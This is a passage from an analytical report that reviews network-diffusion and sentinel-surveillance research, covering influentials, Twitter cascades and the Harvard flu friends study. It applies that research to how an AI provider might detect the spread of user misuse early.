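Watts and Dodds say that their models are neither realistic nor exhaustive, and that only real-world evidence can settle whether influentials matter. They had to invent the networks because little was known about who influences whom in large populations. They don't deny that influential people exist or are sometimes important, but they argue that the conditions in which influentials mattered most in the simulations are unlikely to be common.

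The evidence for the threshold rule was also limited, and it has little bearing on fraudsters. Watts and Dodds cite a laboratory experiment in which people tried to anticipate the majority choice of a group of 24, and behaved roughly as if they had a threshold of one half. They also cite the economist Peyton Young's finding that threshold rules fit the spread of hybrid corn better than a Bass-style model.

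All the models in the 2007 paper assume that a choice becomes more attractive as more people make it, which may not hold for misuse. A new fraud, for example, pays best while few people know about it, so people might copy the first few successes eagerly and lose interest later.

Adweek reports in *Is the Tipping Point Real?* that Gladwell responded to Watts by saying academic articles can only uncover a small piece of the bigger picture. The marketing writer Seth Godin argued in *The Hyping Point* (2008) that Watts's work did nothing to discredit Gladwell's book, because nobody had claimed that one influential person could change the herd alone. Godin's argument fairly defends a modest version of the hypothesis, but it is harder to reconcile with Gladwell's own sentence about a handful of exceptional people.

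In *Opinion leaders' role in innovation diffusion*, van Eck, Jager and Leeflang replied more specifically that earlier simulations considered only where opinion leaders sit in a network and ignored other differences between them and their followers. In their own data, opinion leaders were more central, but also knew more about the product, were more innovative and tended to care less about social norms.

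If that holds generally, it weakens the argument that hubs are hard to persuade. Someone with 12 contacts will adopt after a single contact does if their threshold is about 8% or lower, and a person who cares little about norms may well have one that low. Watts had already noted in 2002 that well-connected people with low thresholds would make ideal early adopters. But opinion leaders who are bold about consumer products may be cautious about misuse, as Becker's respected health directors were about diabetes screening.

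Van Eck (2013), in *The Invisible Force that Shapes Our World*, also cites a study by Barak Libai, Eitan Muller and Renana Peres, who found that targeting influentials speeds up the adoption of a new product and expands its potential market share. This does not directly contradict Watts and Dodds, who mostly measured how far a cascade from a single starter eventually spreads. A company could profit from selling the same number of products a year sooner. Speed matters to a provider too, since it has less time to build a safeguard when well-connected people make a misuse spread faster.

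Other work is even less favourable to hubs than the 2007 paper. *Network hubs cease to be influential in the presence of low levels of advertising* compares cascades started by a very central person with those started by a random one. Cascades started by the central person do noticeably better if people can learn only from their contacts. This advantage collapses when even a little information reaches people from outside, for example through advertising or the news. This happened in every network tested, including several real ones. People can read about a new way to misuse an AI system on a public website, so hubs may seldom have this advantage in spreading misuse.

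Watts also criticised how people identify influentials. According to Adweek, he complained that supporters of the tipping point start with a trend that has already happened, such as the revival of Hush Puppies shoes, and work backwards to whoever adopted it first. Investigators can make the same mistake with a misuse of AI. They will always find somebody who did it first, but that person may have had no special influence, and many others may have tried something similar without being copied. In an interview with Science News, Peter Dodds compared the spread of an idea to a forest fire. He argued that nobody credits the fire to an unusually powerful match, because the same match would have done nothing in the rain.

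### Would hubs give early warning of misuse?

Whether hubs would take up a misuse early depends on how people decide to adopt it.

If 10% of a population has taken up a misuse and people's contacts are a random sample of that population, a hub with 100 contacts will know roughly ten adopters. About four in ten people with five contacts will know at least one. The table shows how three rules would affect a hub who knows ten adopters and a person with five contacts who knows one. The numbers in the rules are illustrative, except for the 18% threshold.

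| Rule for adopting | Five contacts, one adopter | 100 contacts, ten adopters |
|---|---|---|
| At least 18% of contacts have adopted | Adopts | Does not adopt |
| At least two contacts have adopted | Does not adopt | Adopts |
| Each adopting contact has a 5% chance of passing it on | 5% chance | 40% chance |

Under the first rule, the hub waits until 18 of the 100 contacts have adopted. By then, about 18% of the whole population has probably adopted too. That is within the range where Rogers thought an innovation takes off, so watching hubs would give almost no warning.

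Watching people with few contacts instead would help the provider little, because there are far too many of them. In a threshold network with an average of 5.75 contacts, about 49% of people have five or fewer. Even if every early case came from that group, the enrichment would be only about two. By the earlier formula, that gives a lead time of one doubling of the misuse.

Under the other two rules, hubs adopt early and could make good sentinels. The textbook *The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist* (2021) likewise says that hubs easily reach a fixed number of adopting contacts but have difficulty reaching a fixed fraction. In simulations for *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion*, Tschofenig and Guilbeault (2025) found that influence tended to flow from people with few ties towards people with many when people adopted only after a certain fraction of their contacts had. This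 reversal did not occur when the threshold was a fixed number of contacts. In a set of American school friendship networks, it also faded at thresholds of 20% or more, because little spread at all.

It is uncertain which rule misuse follows, and the rule probably varies. A person may adopt a prompt that gets round a safeguard after hearing of it from one contact, as in simple contagion, because they can test it in a minute. A fraud that requires buying stolen card numbers is riskier, and a cautious person might wait for two or three people to vouch for it. The fractional rule makes most sense where people notice how many of their contacts are holding back, as they might with a new way of dressing. Misusers usually hide what they do, so a newcomer may not know what share of their contacts has adopted. This gives some reason to expect hubs to adopt early, if they are willing to misuse the system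 at all. Hubs have been early in some settings. *Friendship paradoxes in networks* (2026), a review, covers research in which the 0.01% of users with the most connections gave earlier warning than a sample of people's friends.

A provider with good records of an old misuse could check which rule the misuse followed as it spread. Cencetti, Contreras and colleagues (2023), in *Distinguishing simple and complex contagion processes on networks*, simulated several kinds of contagion on nine networks of real contacts, from places such as schools, a hospital and a workplace. Well-connected people consistently tended to adopt early under simple contagion, but sometimes tended to adopt late under a fractional threshold.

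In the workplace network, this ordering alone separated threshold spread from the other kinds with a score of 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A fuller version of the method still classified more than 70% of cases correctly when the researchers could see only a random 20% of the people. It did worse when they could see only the first people to adopt, so it is better suited to studying a past misuse than to recognising the rule in the first days of a new misuse. It also requires knowing roughly how many contacts each person has, which a provider's logs may not show.

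Total case counts are a less reliable guide. In *Simpson's paradox explains the ubiquity of nonlinear, threshold, and complex contagions*, Hébert-Dufresne, Allard and colleagues (2026) modelled simple contagion in groups of 20 people, with faster spread in some groups than in others. Groups with few cases were mostly slow, and those with many were mostly fast. In the pooled data, the contagion therefore seemed to spread very little until a group reached a certain number of cases and then to speed up suddenly, as if people had been waiting for enough others to go first.

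A provider could be misled in the same way if it combined data from a forum of professional fraudsters, where a new scam spreads quickly among members, with data from a forum of hobbyists, where it hardly spreads. The provider might conclude that people were following a threshold rule and stop watching hubs, although hubs in both forums were among the first to adopt. To avoid that error, it would have to analyse each forum separately.

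## Field studies of hubs, early buyers and the spread of products

Watts and Dodds's simulations could not show whether real hubs adopt things early, or whether they cause others to follow. Researchers have studied both questions in social networks, shops and villages. None of these studies is about misuse. Their subjects bought snacks, shared links or learned about infant health, and had little reason to hide it, so the results apply only loosely to people who misuse an AI system.

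### Hubs as early adopters

Some of the most direct support for watching hubs comes from a 2009 marketing study of how several innovations spread through a Korean social network. The researchers knew who was connected to whom and when each person adopted. Hubs needed more of their contacts to adopt before they did, but they had so many contacts that they still adopted sooner than other people.

For example, suppose a hub with 200 contacts waits until three of them have adopted, while someone with five contacts waits for one. When 2% of people have adopted, about four of the hub's contacts will have done so, but the other person has about a one in ten chance of knowing any adopters.

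The researchers also reported that a small sample of hubs was enough to forecast early on whether an innovation would succeed. Innovative hubs mainly affected how fast an innovation spread, and hubs who followed others mainly affected how many people eventually adopted it. If misuse works the same way, a provider that sees a few innovative hubs take up a new scam should prepare for it to grow quickly, but can't yet tell how common it will become. Hubs would also lose their head start if their contacts hid what they were doing.

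In *Identifying Influential and Susceptible Members of Social Networks* (2012), Aral and Walker give a reason to doubt that influential people quickly adopt things they hear of from friends. Aral and Walker ran an experiment with a Facebook app for sharing opinions about films. When someone used the app, it automatically notified a random selection of that person's friends. Friends tend to have similar tastes, so two of them may adopt the same product without either influencing the other. Randomizing the notifications allowed Aral and Walker to separate influence from similarity.

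Over 44 days, 7,730 users of the app sent 41,686 notifications, which led 976 friends to adopt it, or about one for every 43 sent. Men were 49% more influential than women, and people over 31 were 51% more influential than people under 18. Influence here means how persuasive a user's notifications were, not how many friends the user had, so the more influential users were not necessarily hubs.

Aral and Walker then used their estimates for age, sex and relationship status to score 12 million Facebook users. Highly influential people tended not to be susceptible to influence, and almost nobody scored high on both. These scores are predictions from a few profile details, so they are weaker evidence than the experiment. If the pattern holds for misuse, influentials would be poor sentinels for anything that spreads by persuasion, because they would be among the last to be persuaded.

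They could still adopt a misuse early if they discovered it themselves. In the experiment, single people adopted the app without prompting 31% more often than people who listed no relationship status, and were 71% more influential. Aral and Walker caution that influence may depend on what is spreading. For example, someone whose friends trust their taste in films may have no influence over whether those friends try a scam.

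### Hubs as causes

Field trials can test whether well-connected people make something spread further. *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments* (Airoldi and Christakis, 2024) reports one of the largest, which studied 24,702 people in 176 villages in Honduras. Health workers visited selected households monthly for 22 months to teach them about maternal and infant health. In some villages the researchers chose these households at random. In others they picked households at random and then chose a friend of each one instead, because people's friends have more connections on average than they do. The share of households chosen also varied by village.

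Two years after the first survey, the researchers measured 117 kinds of knowledge, attitudes and practices among all the participants, including those the health workers had never visited. For 34 of the 117, choosing friends achieved the same result across the village with 7.4% fewer households on average. When the researchers adjusted for how many visits households had actually received, choosing friends did better on 93 of the 117, but the average reduction fell to 2.9%. Some effects reached the friends of a household's friends.

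The trial therefore supports the idea that better-connected people spread things further, but the advantage was modest. It tested people's friends, who are only somewhat better connected than average, rather than the biggest hubs. The researchers also chose who received the lessons first, so the results can't show whether well-connected villagers would have sought them out early.

Trials that recruited the best-connected people have had mixed results. Hsiao and Christakis review several in which these people did no better than randomly chosen ones, and sometimes did worse. They also reanalysed an earlier trial in Honduras that promoted multivitamins and chlorine for purifying water. For each product, the researchers had recruited, in nine villages, the 5% of people whom others named most often.

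Villagers took up chlorine less readily than vitamins. They redeemed fewer of their chlorine tickets in villages where a few people held a larger share of the ties. They redeemed slightly more of their vitamin tickets in such villages, though mainly because of one village. With only nine villages for each product, other differences between the villages could explain the results.

A simulation by Hsiao and Christakis shows that adoption by hubs can fail to spread to everyone else. They gave 100 simulated people an average of seven contacts each and an adoption threshold of 15%, and made the ten best-connected people the first adopters. Everyone eventually adopted when the ties were random, but only slightly more than half did when the ties were concentrated on a few people. If people take up a misuse only after enough of their contacts have, it may stall even after several well-connected users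 adopt it.

Bakshy, Hofman and colleagues (2011), in *Everyone's an Influencer*, looked for influential people among 1.6 million Twitter users who started 74 million cascades by posting links over two months in 2009. When someone posted a link that a person they followed had already posted, the researchers credited the earlier poster with influence. This probably exaggerates influence, since people who follow each other have similar interests and may find the same link separately. The largest cascades tended to come from users who had many followers and whose earlier links had spread.

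Bakshy and colleagues calculated how much influence a marketer would get per dollar if users charged one cent per follower to post a link. If finding each user cost another $100, users with roughly average influence were the best value. The most influential users became the best value only when finding each one cost about $1,000. These calculations used observed behaviour and were not tested in a real campaign. They suggest that someone selling a fraud kit could reasonably promote it through many small accounts, and a provider watching only large accounts would miss that promotion.

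### Broadcast and person-to-person spread

Goel, Hofman and colleagues, in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (2016), describe two ways something can become widely adopted. It can spread through a single large broadcast, like a newspaper article, or from person to person over many generations, like flu, with each person directly responsible for only a fraction of the adoptions. Most real cases fall somewhere in between.

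Goel, Watts and Goldstein reconstructed cascades in seven online settings to find out which kind is more common (*The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks*, 2012). They counted someone as a starter if nobody they could trace had influenced that person to adopt. They could see who had recruited whom in three settings, and in the other four they assumed that people followed the first of their contacts to adopt.

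| What people adopted | Adoptions | Cascades that ended with the starter | Adoptions by starters or people they directly influenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Yahoo site for reporting kind acts | 59,000 | 89% | 99% |
| A tool for watching videos together | 374,000 | 73% | 96% |
| An online puzzle game | 2,900 | 94% | 97% |
| News stories on Twitter | 288,000 | 95% | 98% |
| YouTube videos on Twitter | 1.3 million | 96% | 96% |
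| A Facebook app about friends' politics | 2,500 | 84% | 94% |
| Paid internet calls | 1.8 million | 92% | 94% |

The average cascade had 1.1 to 1.4 members, including the starter, so about 70% to 90% of all adopters were starters. The Bass model is a reason not to rely on tracing the contacts of the very first misusers. If misuse spreads like these products, there is also reason not to rely on tracing the contacts of later ones.

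Small cascades are common in diseases too. Bird flu may have jumped to humans hundreds of times, usually infecting only a few people. But a disease can also cause a rare, enormous epidemic that accounts for most of the infections. Goel and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in adoptions and did not find it. In every setting, cascades of more than ten people accounted for less than 10% of adoptions.

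The four largest cascades in the study, all on Twitter, looked more like broadcasts, extending only a few steps from the user who started them. In two of them, nearly everyone had reposted directly from one user with a very large following. Two of the four came from separate postings of the same new Justin Bieber video, which was also getting heavy publicity elsewhere.

A broadcast can leave a provider very little time between the first cases of a misuse and mass use. Spread from person to person can leave more. Suppose that about a thousand people will take up a misuse, and that each recruits two more a week later. There will be one case in the first week, 31 in total by the fifth and 1,023 by the tenth. A provider that notices the misuse in the fifth week has five weeks to respond before it reaches all of them.

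Suppose instead that a popular account shows the same method to 100,000 followers, and 1% of them try it that day, giving the provider a thousand cases. Users in a watched group might still be more likely than others to try the method, but they would do so at almost the same time as everyone else. If the number of cases doubles every two hours, an enrichment of 20 gives a lead time of less than nine hours. The provider might learn more by watching the popular accounts and websites where people publish such methods.

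Goel and colleagues found that Twitter cascades generally ended within a day or two, but reposting a link takes almost no effort. People were much slower to adopt some of the other products. The paid calling service spread slowly even though its cascades were shallow. They extended over several years, and 94% of buyers had either started a cascade or been directly influenced by someone who had.

When a misuse is broadcast, everyone hears of it at once, but people still have to decide whether to try it and get what they need. A scam that requires only a copied prompt could become common overnight, while one that requires stolen bank details or accomplices could take months, which would give people who already have them a head start.

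Goel and colleagues describe two exceptions to shallow spread. An internet chain letter passed through hundreds of generations over more than ten years. In surveys where participants recruit the next participants, chains routinely continue for many generations because recruiters receive substantial payments. A fraud ring that pays its members to recruit others gives them a similar incentive, so its methods might spread from person to person slowly enough for a provider to notice them before they become widespread.

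### What early buyers foretell

Early users may take up a misuse that never spreads to others. *Harbingers of Failure* (Anderson, Lin and colleagues, 2015) identified shoppers who systematically buy new products that flop. The more of a new product these shoppers buy early on, the less likely it is to succeed.

The evidence comes from a large chain of American convenience stores. *Big Data Knows You Like Losers* (HKUST, 2017), an account of the research published by a Hong Kong university, reports that the study used more than ten million transactions in 111 stores and covered nearly 128,000 customers over two years. Harbingers often buy things that other customers don't, so a shop that counts only total early sales may mistake their enthusiasm for wider demand.

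Anderson and colleagues could identify harbingers from their past purchases, so these people were not early to failures merely by chance, and being early may be a lasting trait. A provider might likewise have some users who try every odd new use of a system, including harmful ones that nobody else wants. Watching them would reveal many new misuses, and the enrichment could be high, but it would give little warning of which misuses were about to become common.

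A provider with good records could use this by checking which accounts had been early to misuses that later spread and which had been early to misuses that died out. A new case from the first group would then deserve more attention than one from the second. The provider would need a record of both kinds of misuse for each user, and bans would again cut that record short.

Harbingers can be informative without influencing anybody. In *The Surprising Breadth of Harbingers of Failure* (2019), Simester and his colleagues found postal districts whose residents bought products that other people were less likely to buy. These residents also gave money to election candidates who were less likely to win, and their house prices rose more slowly than in neighbouring districts. After studying households that had moved, the researchers concluded that the pattern came more from where people chose to live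 than from neighbours influencing each other. Similarly, a group of users could be useful sentinels because they share the needs of later misusers, even if the two groups never meet.

A company can also change how its early adopters behave by changing who gets a product first. Catalini and Tucker (2017), in *When Early Adopters Don't Adopt*, studied this at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where in 2014 researchers offered all 4,494 undergraduates $100 worth of Bitcoin each. About 3,100 students joined the experiment, according to MIT News, and had five days to sign up for a waiting list, fill in a survey and set up a digital wallet.

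Catalini and Tucker identified students who would naturally adopt early and made some of them wait while their peers received Bitcoin. Those who had to wait were more likely to abandon Bitcoin, and their rejection then spread to other students. Catalini and Tucker argue that early adopters need to feel distinctive, and that ignoring this need is counterproductive for a company launching a technology.

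The first users of a system therefore partly reflect how the provider released it. If large businesses get access first, enthusiasts who have to wait may lose interest, and their early experiments would then be missing from the records. A group watched after an open release may behave differently from one watched after a staged release.

Misusers may care less than the MIT students about being first. A fraudster who can make money with a chatbot has a reason to keep using it even if thousands of others got access sooner. People who break a system's safeguards for the prestige of doing it first are probably more like the students.

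The experiment also suggests watching what early users give up. If the first people to try a scam drop it within days, others who know them may lose interest too, so the scam is probably less urgent than one they keep running. But a provider has to check that they stopped and didn't move to new accounts or another company's system.

### How well anyone can predict a cascade

A provider may notice a new misuse early and still not know whether it will spread. The Twitter data show how hard spread can be to predict, even with far more information than a provider is likely to have.

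Bakshy and colleagues used each user's record in the first month to predict how far that user's links would spread in the second. They gave their model the user's number of followers, the number of people the user followed, how often the user posted, when the user had joined and how far the user's earlier links had spread. The only two factors that mattered were the number of followers and how often those followers had reposted the user's earlier links.

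When the researchers grouped users with similar predictions, the model predicted each group's average almost exactly, accounting for 98% of the variation between groups. But it accounted for only 34% of the variation between individual users. Most people with many followers and past success still did not start large cascades, because these were so rare; the median link was never reposted.

Bakshy and colleagues tested whether the model did badly because it ignored what the links were about. They paid people to rate a sample of 1,000 links on how interesting they were, how positive they made the raters feel and whether the raters would share them. After removing spam, dead links and foreign-language pages, they had 795 to analyse. More interesting links spread further on average, but adding the ratings did not improve the predictions.

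The researchers attribute this to the problem behind Watts's complaint about the tipping point, which is that people explain success by looking only at successes. A link that spread widely may well be funny or surprising, but so are many links that hardly spread. A scam's cleverness may be an equally poor guide to whether it will spread.

False alarms are hard to avoid when few kinds of misuse become common. Suppose a provider sees 1,000 new kinds of misuse in a year, and ten of them will become common. A test that picks out eight of those ten and wrongly flags only 5% of the rest will flag about 58 in total, and about six in seven of those will be false alarms. The test could still be useful, since it leaves the provider far fewer cases to examine.

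The Twitter results don't necessarily conflict with the claim that a sample of hubs can forecast success in the Korean network, because the two forecasts use different information. Bakshy and colleagues made their predictions from what users had done before they posted a link, while the Korean forecast relied on whether hubs adopted the innovation itself. It is easier to judge how far something will spread once some people have had the chance to take it up or ignore it.

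A provider could also wait to see how quickly a misuse grows, but this uses up lead time. In the earlier example, where misuse doubles every two weeks, waiting for three doublings to confirm the trend would take six of the nearly nine weeks available, leaving less than three to build and release a safeguard.

Bakshy and colleagues advise marketers to target many potential influencers and rely on their average performance, rather than bet on a few exceptional people. A provider could similarly prepare quick responses to many new misuses, such as a simple filter for each, and save the safeguards that take more work for those that keep growing. This approach suits fake reviews or minor scams, where a few cases do little harm and the provider can be wrong about most of them without serious consequences. But if a user gets help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people, the provider should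 act on the first case, whether or not anyone else is likely to copy it.

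## Early detection through well-connected people: flu and social media studies

Well-connected people tend to encounter whatever is spreading through a network before others do, but finding them usually requires a map of who knows whom. Christakis and Fowler tested an easier way, which is to choose people at random, ask each to name a few friends, and monitor the friends. This method gave early warning of flu at an American university, and later researchers adapted it to Twitter.

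### Why friends are better connected

Like the trial in Honduras, the method relies on the fact that, on average, people's friends have more friends than they do. The sociologist Scott Feld showed this in 1991, and researchers call it the friendship paradox. It arises because someone with many friends appears on more people's lists of friends than someone with few.

If people have μ friends on average, and the variance (the average squared distance from that mean) is σ², then the average number of friends that a friend has is

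μ + σ²/μ

Garcia-Herranz and colleagues derive the formula by going through everyone's list of friends. Someone with *k* friends appears on *k* lists and adds *k* to the total each time, contributing *k*² in all. The formula is the sum of all the *k*² divided by the number of names on the lists.

Suppose that in a group of 100 people, half have two friends and half have ten. The mean is 6 and everyone is 4 away from it, so the variance is 16. A friend therefore has 6 + 16/6 friends on average, or about 8.7. Counting gives the same answer. If everyone lists their friends, 500 of the 600 names belong to people with ten friends and 100 to people with two.

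The gain disappears if everyone has the same number of friends, and it can disappear if people befriend only those like themselves. If the people with ten friends knew only each other, the formula would still hold for all 600 names taken together. But if randomly chosen people each named one friend, those friends would have six friends on average, the same as the people who named them.

The method also works best with small samples. If researchers sample a share γ of a population and list all the friends of everyone in the sample, someone with *k* friends gets onto the list with probability

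1 − (1 − γ)^k

With a 1% sample, a person with ten friends is nearly five times as likely to be on the list as a person with two. With a 50% sample, almost everybody is on the list, so the person with ten friends is only 1.3 times as likely to be on it.

### Flu at Harvard

Christakis and Fowler studied Harvard undergraduates in the autumn of 2009, during the H1N1 flu pandemic. They invited 1,300 randomly chosen students, and 396 agreed to take part. Each could name up to three friends who might want to join, and 425 of those friends did. The researchers counted the 77 students who belonged to both groups only as friends, which left 319 in the random group and 744 students in total. Removing the 77 probably made the random group slightly less connected than the student body as a whole, so the comparison may exaggerate the friends' lead a little.

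The researchers collected flu diagnoses by medical staff from 1 September to 31 December, mostly from the university health service. From 23 October they also emailed the students twice a week to ask about symptoms, and counted anyone with a fever and at least two other symptoms, such as a cough and a sore throat, as a flu case.

| | Diagnoses by medical staff | Students' own reports |
|---|---|---|
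| Share of students who had flu by 31 December | 8% | 32% |
| Friend group's lead (95% interval) | 13.9 days (9.9 to 16.6) | 3.2 days (2.2 to 4.3) |
| First day with a statistically significant lead | Day 16 | Day 39 |
| Time from that day to the estimated peak | 46 days | 83 days |

Among the same students in the same outbreak, the lead in diagnoses was more than four times the lead in self-reports. Students who saw a doctor were probably sicker than those who only reported symptoms, but that doesn't explain why the friends' lead was so much longer in diagnoses. A provider would face the same uncertainty, because the lead time it measured would depend on what it counted as a case of misuse.

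The friends caught flu earlier, but not more often. By the end of the year medical staff had diagnosed 7.5% of the friend group and 7.8% of the random group, or about 32 and 25 students, so any excess of cases among the friends was temporary. In the curves that Christakis and Fowler fitted for an earlier version of the paper, diagnoses at first doubled about every 16 days. At that rate, a lead of 13.9 days means that diagnoses were initially slightly less than twice as common in the friend group as in the random group. This modest difference gave a useful warning only because flu spread fairly slowly.

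The 46 days in the table run from the day an analyst could first have seen the two groups diverge to the day new diagnoses peaked, so they are not a lead time in this report's sense. The researchers found the divergence only afterwards, by repeating the analysis for each day with only the data up to that day. It appeared on day 16, which was 16 September, and they did not start recruiting students until 23 October. The fitted curves imply that fewer than ten of the students had been diagnosed by day 16, so a few different cases might have moved the signal by weeks. An analyst who tests for a difference every day also has many chances to see one by luck.

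The 83-day figure is weaker still, because it puts the estimated peak on day 122 (day 39 plus 83), the last day of the study.

Even a reliable two-week lead may be too short for some responses. Christakis and Fowler cite models in which vaccinating a third of New York-sized city's residents would save lives only if it happened a month earlier than usual. But official American flu figures lagged the epidemic by one to two weeks, so two weeks' warning would have been a real improvement.

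Being named as a friend by other students predicted early illness better than anything students reported about themselves. Each additional student who named someone as a friend was associated with that person being diagnosed 5.7 days earlier. Students who rated themselves as popular did not get flu sooner, and neither did those who named more friends, though most named the maximum of three. Students whose friends did not know each other were diagnosed about 32 days earlier than those whose friends all knew each other, perhaps because separate circles give an infection more ways to reach someone.

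### From hashtags to flu signals

Garcia-Herranz and colleagues tried the method on a much larger network. They used six months of Twitter data from 2009, covering 40 million users and 1.5 billion follower links. They tracked hashtags (keywords users add to mark a message's topic) instead of flu.

They drew five random samples of 50,000 users and, for each sample, an equal number of accounts that its users followed. The followed accounts were earlier than the randomly sampled users on 30 of the 32 most widespread hashtags, and their average lead was 7.1 days.

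The researchers then looked more closely at 24 hashtags that first appeared during the study and were used more than 20,000 times. Over repeated samples, the followed accounts led about 80% of the time, but the lead was statistically significant only 53% of the time. The lead ranged from nothing or a few hours to 20 days. For #openwebawards, the two groups differed significantly by day 13, which was 15 days before daily use peaked.

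The method failed for #beatcancer, part of a one-day campaign in which each message raised a donation. The hashtag spread so fast that well-connected accounts had no measurable head start. For #health, the followed accounts used the hashtag later than the randomly chosen ones.

Part of the average lead may come from how often people post rather than from contagion. The followed accounts sent 154 messages each over the six months, against 55 for the random accounts, and people who post more tend to mention any topic sooner. To check for this, Garcia-Herranz and colleagues shuffled the times at which people had used each hashtag, which preserves how active each person was but removes any effect of spread between them. For about two-thirds of the hashtags, the real lead fell outside the range that shuffling produced, which suggests that those hashtags passed from person to person.

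These results are limited evidence of how a live scheme would perform, because the researchers chose hashtags that they already knew had succeeded. For the closer look at 24 hashtags, they also sampled only from people who eventually used each one, and nobody has that list while a hashtag is still spreading. Small trends would also be hard to detect. A random sample of 50,000 from 40 million users would include about 25 of the people using a hashtag with 20,000 users, but probably at most one of those using a hashtag with 400.

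Researchers later tested whether well-connected Twitter users could give warning of flu itself. They collected more than 250 million messages posted in mainland Spain between December 2012 and April 2015, and used a text classifier to find nearly 20,000 people who wrote that they had flu symptoms. They chose users who followed more than 1,000 accounts as sentinels. That number appears on each user's profile, so this method doesn't require a map of the network.

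On average, these users mentioned their symptoms about ten days before other users did. The lead was about two and a half weeks in 2013–14 and one and a half in 2014–15, but less than a week in 2012–13, when it was not statistically significant. Mentions of flu also rose prematurely, about 15 weeks before the epidemic peaked, possibly because people mistook autumn colds for flu.

The sentinels' messages improved forecasts of official flu cases five or six weeks later, though a forecast based only on the previous week's cases was already quite accurate. The researchers also tried to identify early posters from their activity, their movements, the topics they wrote about and the number of accounts they followed. Their model was right about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the number of accounts followed was the most useful clue.

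### How much warning hubs give

Field studies cover only a few outbreaks, so Herrera, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Disease Surveillance on Complex Social Networks*, simulated thousands of them. They used an artificial network with a few very large hubs, a network of Venezuelan engineering students who shared classes, and a network of people who used the same public Wi-Fi hotspots in Montreal. In each network they monitored 1% of the people and measured how much earlier the infection reached 1% of that group than 1% of the whole population.

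The table shows the average lead from watching the best-connected people. Contagiousness is the number of people one infected person infects at the start of an outbreak.

| Network | Each case infects three others | Each case infects five others |
|---|---|---|
| Venezuelan students | 2.5 days | 0.7 days |
| Artificial network with large hubs | 27 days | 15.2 days |
| Montreal Wi-Fi users | 35 days | 18.1 days |

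Most of the Venezuelan students had a similar number of contacts, so even the best-connected gave little warning, and friends of randomly chosen students gave no better warning than the randomly chosen students themselves. In the other two networks, friends gave some warning, though less than the best-connected members did.

Herrera and colleagues also derived a formula for the lead in the early phase of an outbreak. It uses eigenvector centrality, a score that is higher for people whose contacts are themselves well connected. If the average score is *c* in the whole network and *c*ₛ in the watched group, and the outbreak grows at rate *r*, then

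lead time = ln(*c*ₛ/*c*) / *r*

The doubling time *d* of such an outbreak is ln 2 / *r*, so this is the earlier formula, *d* × log₂*E*, with the ratio of the two scores as the enrichment *E*.

Infections among hubs can also exaggerate how bad an outbreak will be. In the Montreal network, the peak share of hubs infected was 29 times the peak share in the whole population when each case infected three others, and about 15 times when each infected five. An analyst who did not know how contagious the disease was would not know how far to scale down the hub figure. Friends of random people gave a more consistent indication of severity, and Herrera and colleagues recommend monitoring them as a practical compromise.

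More elaborate ways of choosing whom to monitor can increase the lead time. In *Forecasting the Flu*, Shao, Hossain and colleagues (2016) designed groups of sentinels for six simulated cities with millions of inhabitants. These groups gave up to 22 days more lead time than rival methods.

### Watching, vaccinating and recruiting

In Holme's six-person network, the best pairs to watch, to vaccinate and to start an outbreak from had no member in common. He also found that the smallest network in which the best single person differs for each purpose has seven members. The best person to watch is at the centre, a few steps from everyone, so an infection reaches them soon wherever it starts. The best person to vaccinate is the one whose removal breaks the network into the smallest pieces. The best person to start from has many contacts, two of whom know each other, which gives the infection an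 extra route and so helps it survive.

A different person is best for each of the three purposes only within a narrow range of infection rates. When infection is less likely, most outbreaks die out quickly, and the person with the well-linked contacts is best for all three. When infection is more likely, the central person becomes the best starting point as well as the best to watch.

The purposes also call for different groups. According to *A map of approaches to temporal networks*, a good group to vaccinate cuts the network into fragments, while a good group to start a campaign with divides it into regions, one for each member to influence. Sentinels work better when spread out, because two central people who know each other will mostly detect the same outbreaks. Holme therefore warns that the best group to watch is unlikely to consist of the people who rank highest individually.

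Engineers face a similar problem when they decide where to put sensors in a water supply. Jure Leskovec and his colleagues studied it in 2007. In a lecture, Leskovec (2009) describes a city network with 21,000 junctions and 25,000 pipes, for which they simulated 3.6 million contamination scenarios. *Optimizing Sensing*, by Krause and Guestrin, treats choosing which blogs to read to catch the biggest stories as the same kind of problem.

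Checking every possible set of sensors would take too long, so the researchers add one at a time. This works because of diminishing returns, as each new sensor adds less when others already cover the same area. But always picking the sensor with the most benefit per dollar can produce a very poor set. Suppose the budget is $100, one sensor costs $1 and prevents $2 of damage, and another costs $100 and prevents $100. Following this rule means buying the $1 sensor first, which leaves too little money for the other. Leskovec's method builds one set by benefit per dollar and another by benefit alone, and keeps the better one. The result is always at least about 32% as good as the best possible set.

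A provider could similarly choose accounts or forums that cover different kinds of misusers, allowing for the time it takes to review each. The benefits would be hard to know in advance, because a provider has no map of the routes by which a new misuse will spread, whereas water engineers can simulate how a poison will flow through known pipes.

### From flu to misuse

Unlike catching flu, misusing an AI system is a choice, and most people who hear about a scam will never run it. A well-connected user may be the first to hear about one but do nothing, which leaves no trace in the provider's records. Among people willing to run a scam, the well-connected have the clearest head start if one contact is enough to persuade someone. They may have no head start if people wait until a large share of their contacts have done it.

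Misuse is also much rarer than flu. Christakis and Fowler had about 57 flu diagnoses among 744 students. If one user in 10,000 adopted a particular misuse, a group of that size would probably contain no cases.

Students with flu had a reason to see a doctor, and most had given the researchers permission to look at their health records. But people who misuse AI systems try to keep their misuse out of the provider's data. If well-connected misusers are also more experienced at hiding, they could start earlier than others and still appear in that data later than them.

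A social network shows its users' connections, but a chatbot service usually has nothing similar. It may be able to tell that two accounts share a payment card, belong to the same team or joined through the same invitation. Christakis and Fowler did not need to know the exact routes of infection in their flu study, because students with more friends probably also met more people in general. Links between accounts may be less informative, because the members of a team account are usually colleagues, and a fraudster may learn new scams from people who have no visible link to the account.

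A provider that did have such links would gain little by starting from random users, because their contacts are mostly honest too. It could start from known misusers and look at the accounts connected to them, since the friendship paradox also holds among fraudsters. But it knows only the misusers it has caught, and they may be less careful or less well connected than the rest. Fraudsters who work in closed rings would be poor sentinels for what happens outside, like the students whose friends all knew each other, so someone who deals with several rings would be more useful.

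Christakis and Fowler argue that treating the people in a flu sentinel group would probably not spoil the group's value, because they would be only a small fraction of all the central people in a population. Bans are more of a problem for monitoring AI misuse, because a ban removes the misuser from the provider's view and may also lead their contacts to change accounts or stop communicating where the provider can see them.

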